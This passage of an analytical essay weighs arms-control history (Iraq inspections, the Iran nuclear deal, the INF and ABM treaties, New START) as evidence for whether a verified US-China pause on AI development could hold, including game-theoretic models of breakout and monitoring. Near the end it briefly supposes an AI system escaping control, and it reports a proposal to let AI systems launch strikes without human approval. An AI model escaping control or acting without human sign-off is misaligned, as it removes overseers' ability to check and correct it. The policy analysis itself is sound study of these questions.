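Bayes' rule explains only part of the failure, because some of the evidence for weapons was false. Almost everything the agencies believed about mobile biological weapons factories came from an informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressured analysts to change their judgments. But it criticized the agencies because they failed to tell policymakers how thin the evidence was and failed to pass on serious doubts about Curveball before the war.

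### Whether the inspections worked

Many people instead conclude from Iraq that the inspections worked and governments should have believed them. The physical results support this view. By 1996 the inspectors had helped to end programmes that Iraq had tried hard to preserve, and the Survey Group found that monitoring made it complicated and risky to restart biological work in civilian factories. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) judged that before 2002 American agencies had a generally accurate picture of Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes, though they overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. They may have done so partly because they assumed that Iraqi production would keep growing regardless of inspections.

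Sanctions and military threats contributed to Iraq's disarmament. Saddam gave up his weapons to escape sanctions and another attack, and in 2002 he readmitted inspectors only when an invasion seemed likely. The inspectors could not maintain that pressure by themselves. Duelfer argues that the United States could not have kept such a large force around Iraq for long, so Blix's request for months of work also required maintaining an expensive military threat.

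The inspectors in 2003 were also less certain than people often remember. ElBaradei's nuclear finding was right, but Blix did not say that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons. UNMOVIC had compiled a working document on about 100 unresolved disarmament issues, and Iraq had destroyed many of the records that might have settled them. A few more months of searching would have lowered a reasonable person's estimate of the chance that Iraq had such weapons, though probably not to zero. Someone who thought Iraq could hide weapons from any search would hardly have changed their mind.

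Before the war, some advocates of a tough policy worried that inspectors would return to Iraq and find little. A commentary from the Washington Institute, a think tank, warned that governments might then lose the will to continue the monitoring that UN resolutions required. This was a reasonable concern about Iraq's future conduct, but it made an innocent finding look like a problem.

It is also unclear whether a better estimate would have prevented the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into two schools. One thinks the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from banned weapons and Iraq's links to terrorists, and the other thinks it mainly wanted to preserve American dominance. Convincing evidence of disarmament might have stopped the invasion if the first school is right, but would mostly have made it harder to justify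 if the second is.

Bush's statements conflict on whether Saddam could have avoided an invasion. In February 2002 he suggested that Saddam might change if he expected the United States to overthrow him. In April he told an interviewer that he had made up his mind "that Saddam needs to go". In March 2003 he gave Saddam a last chance to leave the country, but said privately that American forces would go in even if he did. By then no inspection report was likely to stop the war. Earlier reports may still have mattered, since the administration had relied heavily on claims about weapons to win support.

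### Rivals of equal strength

Iraq was a defeated country that had to admit inspectors but could not inspect anyone in return. It could not punish the United States for maintaining sanctions or deter an invasion. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, by contrast, each would inspect the other, and each could resume the race if the other withheld what it had promised. Each side's reward for complying would be the other's restraint, which would not require a Security Council vote. The problem of unrewarded compliance should therefore be much less severe between equals, and Iraq is weak evidence that their agreements must fail.

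A false suspicion would also have different consequences. In an article for the political science site Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States invaded mainly to stop a suspected nuclear programme that would have quickly shifted power towards Iraq. A similar suspicion about China would be more likely to lead to sabotage or a renewed race than to an invasion. A mistake would therefore be less immediately catastrophic but perhaps more likely, since a government needs less certainty to restart its own training runs than to start a war.

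Failed searches are hard to learn from whatever the balance of power. American officials who believed that China had a hidden data centre would learn little from inspections that found no violations at the declared ones, and the same would be true of Chinese officials who suspected the United States. China could also cite the CIA's use of UNSCOM as a reason to keep American inspectors out.

An AI agreement could create a version of the cheater's dilemma. Suppose a government secretly trained a model above the agreed limit, regretted it and deleted the model. If it confessed, its rival would wonder whether it had kept a copy, which would be much easier to hide than 690 tons of chemical agents. If it said nothing and inspectors later found traces, few would believe its denials. The parties could encourage confession by agreeing in advance that a government which reported a violation and preserved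 the records would keep most of the agreement's benefits, but this would also somewhat reduce the penalty for cheating.

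## Latency and breakout under verified compliance

A state can pass every inspection and still alarm its rivals, because it may be able to build the forbidden capability soon after deciding to. This ability is called latency. A breakout is a dash, open or secret, from compliance to the forbidden capability, and the response window is the time between the start of a breakout and the point when it is too late to respond. Suppose a forbidden AI model takes ten months to build, monitors need four months to notice the work, and governments need another three to respond. The response would be complete three months before the model was finished. If better chips cut the building time to six months, the response would come a month too late, even with equally good monitoring.

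The American strategist Fred Iklé asked in a 1961 article what should happen after inspectors detect a violation. He had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts the answers Iklé considered. The injured state could rebuild the forces it would have had without the agreement, but a cheat might reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Iklé thought that punishing the cheat as well would deter better, but he doubted that governments would do it. International outrage fades quickly, and the injured government may care more about its other policies than about a violation it can no longer undo.

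### The year that the Iran deal bought

The nuclear deal that Iran signed with six powers in 2015 was meant to guarantee enough time for a response. In 2013 Iran would have needed two to three months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the deal's limits extended this to at least a year for at least a decade. Turning the uranium into a working weapon would have taken longer.

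The Congressional Research Service points out that the text of the deal does not mention a year. The one-year figure follows from the limits on uranium and centrifuges, as a rough calculation shows. A bomb needs about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Making this from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The deal let Iran keep at most 202.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, which would have saved it about 900 units. It could also enrich uranium with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, which together could do about 4,600 units a year. The remaining 4,500 units would have taken roughly a year.

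IAEA inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal's main limits. American and IAEA officials were also confident they would detect a breakout, according to the Congressional Research Service. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. One of his objections was that even a fully compliant Iran could come close to a bomb once the limits expired. The first important enrichment limits were due to expire in January 2026, though others would have lasted until 2031.

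From July 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits, and by February 2021 it had stopped allowing the monitoring the deal required. According to a summary by Legis1, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in May 2025 that Iran could probably produce enough uranium for a bomb in less than a week. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* adds that Iran could have made enough for ten bombs within weeks, but that there was no evidence it was about to start building one.

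Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and a larger war began in February 2026. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants and ended inspections there. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites by November 2026. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the strikes began. The agency cannot establish where that uranium is now, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran has declared but inspectors have never seen.

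This history supports the skeptics only in part. Trump's objection shows that latency can undermine an agreement even when the other side complies, and the 2025 strikes hit a country that could have built a bomb quickly but, as far as American intelligence knew, had not decided to. But Iran did not break out while the deal was in force. After the United States left, Iran's breakout time fell from a year to less than a week. The deal's failure is therefore better evidence that promises, in this case an American one, do not bind than that inspectors cannot prevent a breakout.

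Opponents of the deal reply that it only postponed the problem. FDD, a think tank that opposed the deal, argues in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* that the deal permitted a massive later expansion and that the strikes set Iran back further than diplomacy ever did. The first point is fair, since a renewed deal would have had to replace the expiring limits. The second is hard to judge while nobody can account for the uranium. Strikes also cannot erase what Iran has learned from its research. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* warned before the strikes that Iran's technical progress could make it impossible to restore a one-year breakout time.

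### What shortens an AI breakout

A country that paused AI development would probably keep installing better chips, whereas Iran's permitted centrifuges did not become faster each year. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a pause in which the world's computing power grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about 5 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the pause would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

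More efficient algorithms have a similar effect, because they let a developer build the same model with fewer chips. A limit on computing power then permits more capable models each year, even if nobody breaks it. Researchers might also discover better methods and agree not to use them, which would give a cheat improvements that are ready to use. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose banning dangerous research as well as large training runs, but they admit that new development methods could still weaken their agreement.

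A state can also skip most of the work by stealing a finished model. Unlike uranium, a model can be copied without removing the original. Aarne and Petrie (2025), who study hardware that would enforce AI agreements, note that a state might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, whereas it would have to compromise many to train a forbidden one. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities without a new training run if it spends more computation on each answer. Monitors who looked only for large training runs would miss this.

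Safety research is the most awkward case, because the parties to an agreement would want to encourage it. Training models on human feedback, for example, was partly a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful. A country that spent a pause learning to make its models reliable might end it closer to a system that could do AI research unaided.

### Gan's model of a pause

Gan works out how these pressures affect an agreement between a leader and a follower. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. At first it gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas, and this source runs out as the gap closes. During a pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep adding computing power. The gap in capability stays the same, but the later a secret programme starts, the more chips it has and the less time it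 needs to close the gap.

Let *C* be what a country gets if both keep the pause, *R* what it gets in an open race and *T* what it gets from a breakout that the other side does not answer in time. Monitoring has an intensity *m*, the average number of times a month that it would expose a breakout. If the response window is *w* months, monitors catch a breakout in time with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). A cheat that they catch is back in the race and gets *R*. Cheating therefore does not pay if

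*m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)].

The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. A stronger temptation or a shorter window requires more monitoring. But monitoring costs each country η for every unit of *m*, and neither will pay more than it gains from having a pause instead of a race. So they agree only if

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/η.

In Gan's main example, *C* is 2.5, *T* is 3.2, *R* is 1 and η is 27. This makes ξ about 0.383, and the most monitoring either country will accept is 0.056 findings a month.

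| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The two limits meet 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time is 6.9 months. After that, monitors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. Halving η extends the agreement to month 31.8, when so little of the planned three-year pause remains that the leader would restart before a cheat could catch up. Doubling η rules out the agreement from the first day. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

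Two of Gan's results are awkward for skeptics. First, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a breakout at the start of the pause, because a cheat gains only 0.7 if it succeeds (3.2 instead of 2.5) but loses 1.5 if the other side catches it. Second, a bigger prize does not necessarily shorten the agreement. If control of the technology were worth 5 times as much to both countries, deterrence would require a 62 per cent chance of detection under Gan's formulas. But the countries would also gain more from avoiding a dangerous race and would pay for more monitoring, so the agreement would last slightly longer.

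Even with enough monitoring to deter a breakout, a government that tried one anyway, through miscalculation or recklessness, would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. Leaders who distrust their rival's judgment as well as its honesty would find the 32 per cent chance that an attempt fails much less reassuring.

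The other result concerns an agreement that also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors checking that it does. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, this commitment lowers the chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Applying the same proportional cut to the risk in the main example makes the pause more valuable to both sides, and it lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. The model assumes that safety research does not improve capability. If the research shortened the follower's catch-up time by about a month and a half, the extension would disappear.

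In the model, agreement is harder between equal rivals. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for any agreement in the main example. Rough parity helped make a limit acceptable in the missile talks, but here it leaves less time to respond. Even so, halving the cost of monitoring would let these two countries start a pause.

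All the dates depend on assumed payoffs, for which Gan has no evidence. In the model, monitors never raise a false alarm, and inspections cost money but reveal no secrets. If each country lost as much to espionage as it spent on monitoring, the monitoring cost η would in effect double and the agreement would be impossible. Gan also treats the follower catching up as a decisive defeat for the leader. In the same simulation, a leader that kept waiting and restarted on schedule would still finish first. If finishing first is what counts, the follower's breakout would achieve little and the agreement would be more stable than the dates suggest.

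### What to do about a breakout

Gan's answer to Iklé is simply to resume the race after a violation is detected. Iklé thought that restoring the earlier situation would be a weak deterrent, but that depends on how much the violator values the agreement. In the example, a country's payoff falls from 2.5 to 1 when it loses the pause, which is itself a penalty. If Iklé's violator is no worse off after being caught, it must have expected little from the agreement.

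The leader's threat to resume racing must also be believable. With Gan's payoffs, the leader gets 1 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it would restart. But Gan considers a much more dangerous scenario, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let a cheating follower win than race against it, and the follower would know this. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. A forecast of extreme danger could therefore make both countries want a pause while removing the threat that would enforce it.

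Penalties beyond a return to the race would help. If a side caught cheating also lost 1 through sanctions, the chance of detection needed in the main example would fall from 32 to 22 per cent, and the agreement would last until about month 30. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as stricter inspections or the loss of access to the other side's market. These also suit ambiguous evidence better than an all-out race, because a government can reverse them if the suspicion proves false. But, as in Iraq, they work only if compliance brings relief. The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 while Iran was keeping the deal.

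A harsher proposal relies on sabotage. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a situation they called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which any state that bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to disable the project, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Unlike a treaty penalty, sabotage needs no agreement or shared court, and it stops the dangerous project instead of adding a second one.

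Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that rivals could not see each other's progress well enough. Chips and data centres are easy to count, but a new algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far fewer resources than its American competitors. Progress could also come too fast for spies to report, or be spread across many laboratories. A government might miss a real breakout or attack a harmless project, such as a national cloud computing service.

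False alarms would be common if real breakouts were rare. Suppose a rival attempts a breakout in 2 per cent of years, and spies detect 90 per cent of attempts but raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other years. Only about 27 per cent of alarms would then be real. A government that resumed its own training after every alarm would often end a pause needlessly. One that sabotaged its rival after every alarm would usually be attacking a state that had not attempted a breakout, possibly one with nuclear weapons.

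The attacks on Iran show that sabotage can shut down most of a large enrichment programme, but outsiders now know less about what remains. Iran was also much weaker than its attackers, and a preventive attack between the United States and China would be far riskier. A copied model would also be easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium.

If hardware blocked forbidden computations, no president would have to decide whether an ambiguous signal justified ending a treaty. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a cheat could still secretly manufacture chips without the device, stockpile older ones or tamper with the production line. A mechanism that lets one bloc disable a chip also lets it restrict the other bloc's chips without warning. If hardware limits worked, they would make a breakout take considerably longer, but they would not rule one out.

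### Plan A

Plan A is the most detailed proposal to which Gan's test applies. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published it in July 2026, and its *AI 2040* announcement calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to develop AI together at a controlled speed, pause in 2035 at about the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each would inspect the other's data centres, and researchers would have to publish their findings.

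Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the plan would limit breakout. The two governments would take control of the supply of new chips and use sales records to trace the old ones. The AI Futures Project expects them to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and estimates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan sets a deadline partly because of this estimate and partly because treaties tend to collapse.

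A five-year pause is much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example. One reason is that Gan asks when a secret project could catch up with a paused leader, whereas the AI Futures Project asks when it could gain a decisive advantage. They also make different assumptions about how easily a small project can use the leader's ideas. In Gan's model, the follower's own research is worth only 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power, but the follower still catches up within a year because it absorbs what the leader already knows. If a small project cannot use the leader's ideas without the leader's chips, Plan A has much more time than Gan's example allows.

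Forethought worries more about the chips that inspectors can see. By the late 2030s, a government that seized its own declared data centres might complete an intelligence explosion in days. To guard against this, Plan A proposes placing each country's data centres where the other can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival country.

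The injured side would have to detect the cheating and destroy the cheat's AI infrastructure within days, against a government that had prepared for both. Even if this were possible, Forethought doubts that the injured side would act. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States could destroy China's in return. Nuclear deterrence depends on fear of retaliation, but here the same fear would discourage China from enforcing the treaty. The strikes would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of both economies. And the cheat might already have copied its best model to another site. Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the strikes without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then trigger strikes that destroyed much of both economies before anyone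 had checked it.

Replying to the online critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a member of the Plan A team defended letting governments settle most disputes case by case. That flexibility may be realistic, but it leaves a large gap between an unexplained reading at one data centre and the destruction of all data centres, which Daley's graduated consequences would partly fill.

A simpler change would be to stop the growth in computing power. In Gan's model, this would keep the follower's catch-up time from shrinking, so an agreement worth having on the first day would stay worth having. Forethought leans towards this version, in which developers would make slow progress through better software. It has two drawbacks: software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and larger models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller ones that do not. *Plan A: Suggestions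 For Further Work*, a follow-up post from the project, welcomes the idea and says a limit on computing power might be easier to enforce.

Even a perfect technical design would depend on two governments continuing to want it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual contributors to Plan A gave it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. If the two countries did adopt it, the project's own analysis gave it about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

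## Whether arms control follows political rapprochement

Plan A would need two governments to want a pause and keep wanting it for years. The eighth premise of the skeptical case is that rivals come to want this only after their political relations have improved. If so, better inspections would mostly help countries that no longer have much reason to race.

### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray gave the premise its best-known form in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). According to the book's description on LibraryCat, a library catalogue site, Gray's "Arms Control Paradox" is that the more motivated states are to fight each other, the less interest they have in significant limits on their weapons. Arms control is therefore available only when states don't need it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) repeats Gray's joke that once peace breaks out, arms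 control cannot be far behind.

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) reaches the same conclusion by arguing that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order while China and Russia want to replace it, so the three do not want the same kind of stability. Trachtenberg, a former American defence official, notes that the United States has no need for arms control with Britain or France. He does not object to talks between rivals, but thinks they will probably expose more disagreements than they settle.

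States with opposed goals can still share an interest in saving money or avoiding an accidental war. Trachtenberg also argues that Soviet leaders signed treaties to gain an advantage and then cheated. If he is right, enemies can reach agreements, and his objection is that those agreements are bad.

Even if hostile states rarely sign treaties, the ones they do sign may greatly reduce the risk of war. Suppose friendly states have a 30 per cent chance of signing a treaty in a given year, and the treaty would cut their yearly risk of war from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. Hostile states have only a 3 per cent chance, but their treaty would cut the risk from 2 to 1.5 per cent. The expected benefit of trying is the same in both cases, because the hostile states' treaty is a tenth as likely but would reduce the risk by ten times as much.

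### Three explanations for one pattern

Gray is right that agreements and good relations often come together. Rapprochement may lead to agreements, as he believed, but it may instead result from them, because negotiating and carrying them out gives rivals practice in dealing with each other. Something else, such as a new leader or a frightening crisis, may also cause both.

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, suggests that a frightening crisis can make governments more willing to negotiate. It took the Cuban missile crisis to make leaders feel the danger of nuclear war, and nothing comparable has frightened today's governments. But he doubts that every scare leads to negotiation. In 1983 some Soviet officials may have mistaken NATO's Able Archer exercise for preparations to attack, and it is not obvious that this made either side more willing to negotiate.

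The explanations lead to different advice. If rapprochement has to come first, engineers who work on verification can do little until diplomats succeed. If agreements improve relations, even a modest one is worth having. If rapprochement and agreements both depend on a third factor, governments should prepare inspections in advance and watch for a chance to use them. The order of events helps distinguish these explanations, as do agreements between states that stayed hostile.

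### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It is a useful test because the same two countries failed to agree on these missiles between 1980 and 1983 but succeeded in 1987.

An article in Just Security attributes arms control in the late 1980s to a change in geopolitics, "not negotiating technique," as ideological confrontation eased and the Soviet Union changed from within. Gorbachev had come to power in March 1985.

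Coe and Vaynman stress that inspections became less threatening. Satellites could not reliably follow these missiles, whose mobile launchers could move at night, so in the first talks the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" at almost any missile-related site. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In 1986 the Americans began work on a narrower plan that gave inspectors access to only one missile factory. They knew that the Soviets could hide some violations but judged this risk acceptable. Arguments about verification continued to the end and delayed the treaty after the two sides had settled what to ban.

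The American change of mind supports Coe and Vaynman's argument, because it did not require Washington to trust Moscow. The Soviet change of mind is harder to separate from politics. Soviet bases held much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983, but Gorbachev's government concluded that the military was mostly hiding waste and incompetence. A government that expected an American attack would probably have wanted to hide those weaknesses too. Both Gorbachev and the redesigned inspections therefore seem to have been necessary for the treaty.

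Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, although neither side was sure of the other. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) describes a meeting on 10 September 1987 at which Reagan's officials argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections meant for American policy. Reagan was not convinced that Soviet intentions had changed until mid-1988, and American intelligence agencies took a year longer.

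Confidence therefore came after the treaty, but this doesn't show the treaty produced it. Gorbachev's other policy changes also impressed Reagan, and Gorbachev's rise is the simplest explanation for both those changes and the treaty.

Gray's supporters can reply that Gorbachev's change of course was itself the rapprochement, whatever American intelligence believed. That is a fair reading of 1987, but it makes Gray's thesis much less useful. If experts could not recognize the rapprochement until 18 months after the treaty, a government that waited for proof of it would have missed the chance to sign.

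### Doubt as an opportunity

Vaynman's book turns this into a general theory. Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival, which political scientists usually expect to cause conflict, can also make agreements possible, particularly when the uncertainty comes from political upheaval inside the rival state. A new leader or mass protests make other governments less sure of their old opinion of the rival, without showing that it has become friendly.

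Suppose a government gains 3 from an arms limit if its rival complies and gets 0 if both keep arming. If the rival cheats and there is no monitoring, the government loses 3. Light monitoring reduces that loss to 2, but the monitoring itself lowers the government's payoff by 0.2. Intrusive inspections remove the loss but lower the payoff by 1, mostly because they expose secrets. The table shows the expected value of each arrangement.

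| Chance that the rival would comply | No monitoring | Light monitoring | Intrusive inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | **2.4** | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 1.2 | **1.3** | 1.1 |
| 40% | −0.6 | −0.2 | **0.2** |
| 10% | −2.4 | −1.7 | −0.7 |

A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival won't cheat does best with informal restraint. If upheaval lowers its confidence to 70 per cent, it will want a written agreement with light monitoring. Vaynman calls this hedging. A government that is only 10 per cent confident will sign nothing. If upheaval raises its confidence to 40 per cent, it still expects the rival to cheat, but a treaty with intrusive inspections is now worth trying. Vaynman calls this risking, and the INF Treaty is the main example.

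The example also shows why the number of treaties is a poor measure of restraint. If a perfect spy told the government at 40 per cent which kind of rival it faced, that government would no longer want the treaty. It could rely on informal restraint if the rival was sure to comply, and no agreement would be worth signing if the rival was sure to cheat. Its average result would still rise from 0.2 to 1.2. Accurate intelligence about intentions might therefore lead to fewer treaties without causing more races.

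Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including both bargains between equals and terms imposed on the losers of wars, such as the Treaty of Versailles. The book began as a dissertation, also called *Enemies in Agreement*, in which Vaynman (2014) analysed agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. After controlling for other influences, Vaynman found that leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely. The kind of monitoring states chose depended on their relations before the upheaval, as the theory predicts.

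These results are good evidence that states can reach agreements without trust, but they don't show that agreements between enemies are likely. Vaynman counts fewer than one agreement a year worldwide. The statistical link between unrest and agreements could also exist because something else, such as an economic crisis, caused both. And the case against Gray relies heavily on one scholar, since Vaynman also helped develop the theory of the transparency–security trade-off.

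The book examines four agreements in detail.

| Agreement | Political change beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt and Israel, 1979 | Food riots in Egypt and a new governing party in Israel | A lasting peace |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Gorbachev's rise | The end of the Cold War |
| India and Pakistan, 1999 | New governments in both countries | Fighting at Kargil, in Kashmir, within months |
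| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | A new Iranian president | American withdrawal in 2018 |

Political change came before all four agreements, as the theory requires, although scholars tend to choose cases that illustrate their theories. Relations afterwards varied too much for agreements to be a reliable cause of rapprochement. The Iran deal is the clearest problem for Gray, because Iran and the United States were enemies before, during and after it, yet it kept Iran about a year from a bomb while it lasted.

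Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, make a similar argument from examples rather than a systematic sample. They contrast the INF Treaty, which they regard as the product of a tense period, with SALT I and the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which came during calmer ones. They also point out that the Soviet Union was violating two earlier agreements when the INF talks began, yet the talks still produced a treaty. These examples refute the claim that arms control is impossible between hostile states, but they cannot show how much harder hostility makes it.

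### Treaties that both sides sign to get ahead

Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, uses American records to show that US officials disagreed among themselves about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. If agreements required shared goals, as Trachtenberg claims, those officials would at least have needed to agree with each other.

Secretary of State William Rogers and the chief arms control official, Gerard Smith, thought missile defences were dangerous and wanted to stop them. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, and his deputy, David Packard, thought the United States would be better at building them and wanted 12 sites. In August 1969, the Senate approved money for the first stage only because the vice president broke a tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the full system soon, so they began to favour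 a treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same low level. When Congress seemed willing to fund four sites, they sought a treaty allowing the United States four and the Soviet Union one.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defence sites each, later reduced to one. It also allowed research on new defences and let either side withdraw. Smith and Rogers got immediate limits, while Laird and Packard hoped the United States would use the delay to move ahead. The United States withdrew in 2002.

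Trachtenberg calls this treaty the "poster child" for the Soviet pursuit of advantage. On Maurer's evidence, part of the American government was pursuing advantage too. The treaty still kept both countries' missile defences small for three decades, but it did not stop them from adding offensive weapons. Trachtenberg notes that the largest buildup of Soviet missiles able to attack American forces came after the two countries signed it.

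Maurer adds that adversaries may sign an agreement because they expect different futures. The United States might accept a limit on AI training to preserve its lead, while China accepts it to keep the lead from growing. Such a bargain could work for years, but it could break down if one side learned from an accurate forecast that it was going to lose.

### The end of New START

Hostility can undermine an existing arms control agreement, as it did with New START. The United States and Russia negotiated the treaty in 2010 and extended it in 2021. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and provided for inspections. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 to discourage American aid to Ukraine, but continued to observe the limits. It later offered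 to observe them for another year after the treaty ended. President Trump rejected the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Weisiger had described the problem two years earlier. Each government is tempted to trade its cooperation on arms control for concessions in other disputes, and officials who seem eager for a deal encourage the other side to demand more. Russian officials who wanted to restore arms control had to overcome opposition from colleagues who preferred to save it for bargaining over Ukraine.

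New START's expiry had causes besides hostility between Washington and Moscow. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the difference in the security environment since the negotiations was "night and day", partly because China was rapidly expanding its nuclear arsenal. Trump also wanted a different treaty. *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires* (Albertson, 2026) reports that on the treaty's last day he promised to replace it with a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

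The treaty supports Gray's argument more as an explanation of how agreements end than of how they begin. But Russia gave up the inspections three years before the limits expired, and apparently kept to the limits while the United States was arming its enemy in a war. Neither goodwill nor inspections can explain this restraint. Most likely, Russia saw little benefit in deploying a larger force while the United States also held back.

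### The American–Chinese talks of 2026

Trump and Xi held a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, a year after Trump escalated a trade war with China. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an AP story carried by ABC News, reports that Trump was remarkably warm to Xi but the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November on the technology's risks and benefits, but they did not agree to any limits.

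The two governments also gave the dialogue different names. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue", according to the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). More importantly, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

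On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent spoke, the day before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the dialogue had not yet taken place and that neither government had said who would staff the channel. Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi that month but did not call for slowing down. Even if the dialogue went as Bessent planned, it would produce only shared testing methods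 and a way to send warnings.

The agreement fits Gray's argument, since the two governments reached it as relations warmed and neither would find it hard to keep. But a warning channel could still matter if an AI system escaped control and one country mistook the result for an attack by the other. It is uncertain whether the channel would work in a crisis. Weisiger warns that the more Americans stress the importance of a hotline, the more China can show resolve by not answering it.

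A communication channel does not necessarily lead to arms limits. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, then added thousands of missiles before agreeing to cap them in 1972.

### How much trust a pact needs

Many people blame distrust for the lack of stronger arms control. Trachtenberg quotes Reagan's version of this view, that mistrust leads rivals to arm and not the other way round. Egel and Vaynman answer that arms control has never depended on blind trust, since a government needs to believe that its rival would benefit from an agreement, not that it would comply if nobody was watching. Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that enough monitoring removes the need for trust altogether.

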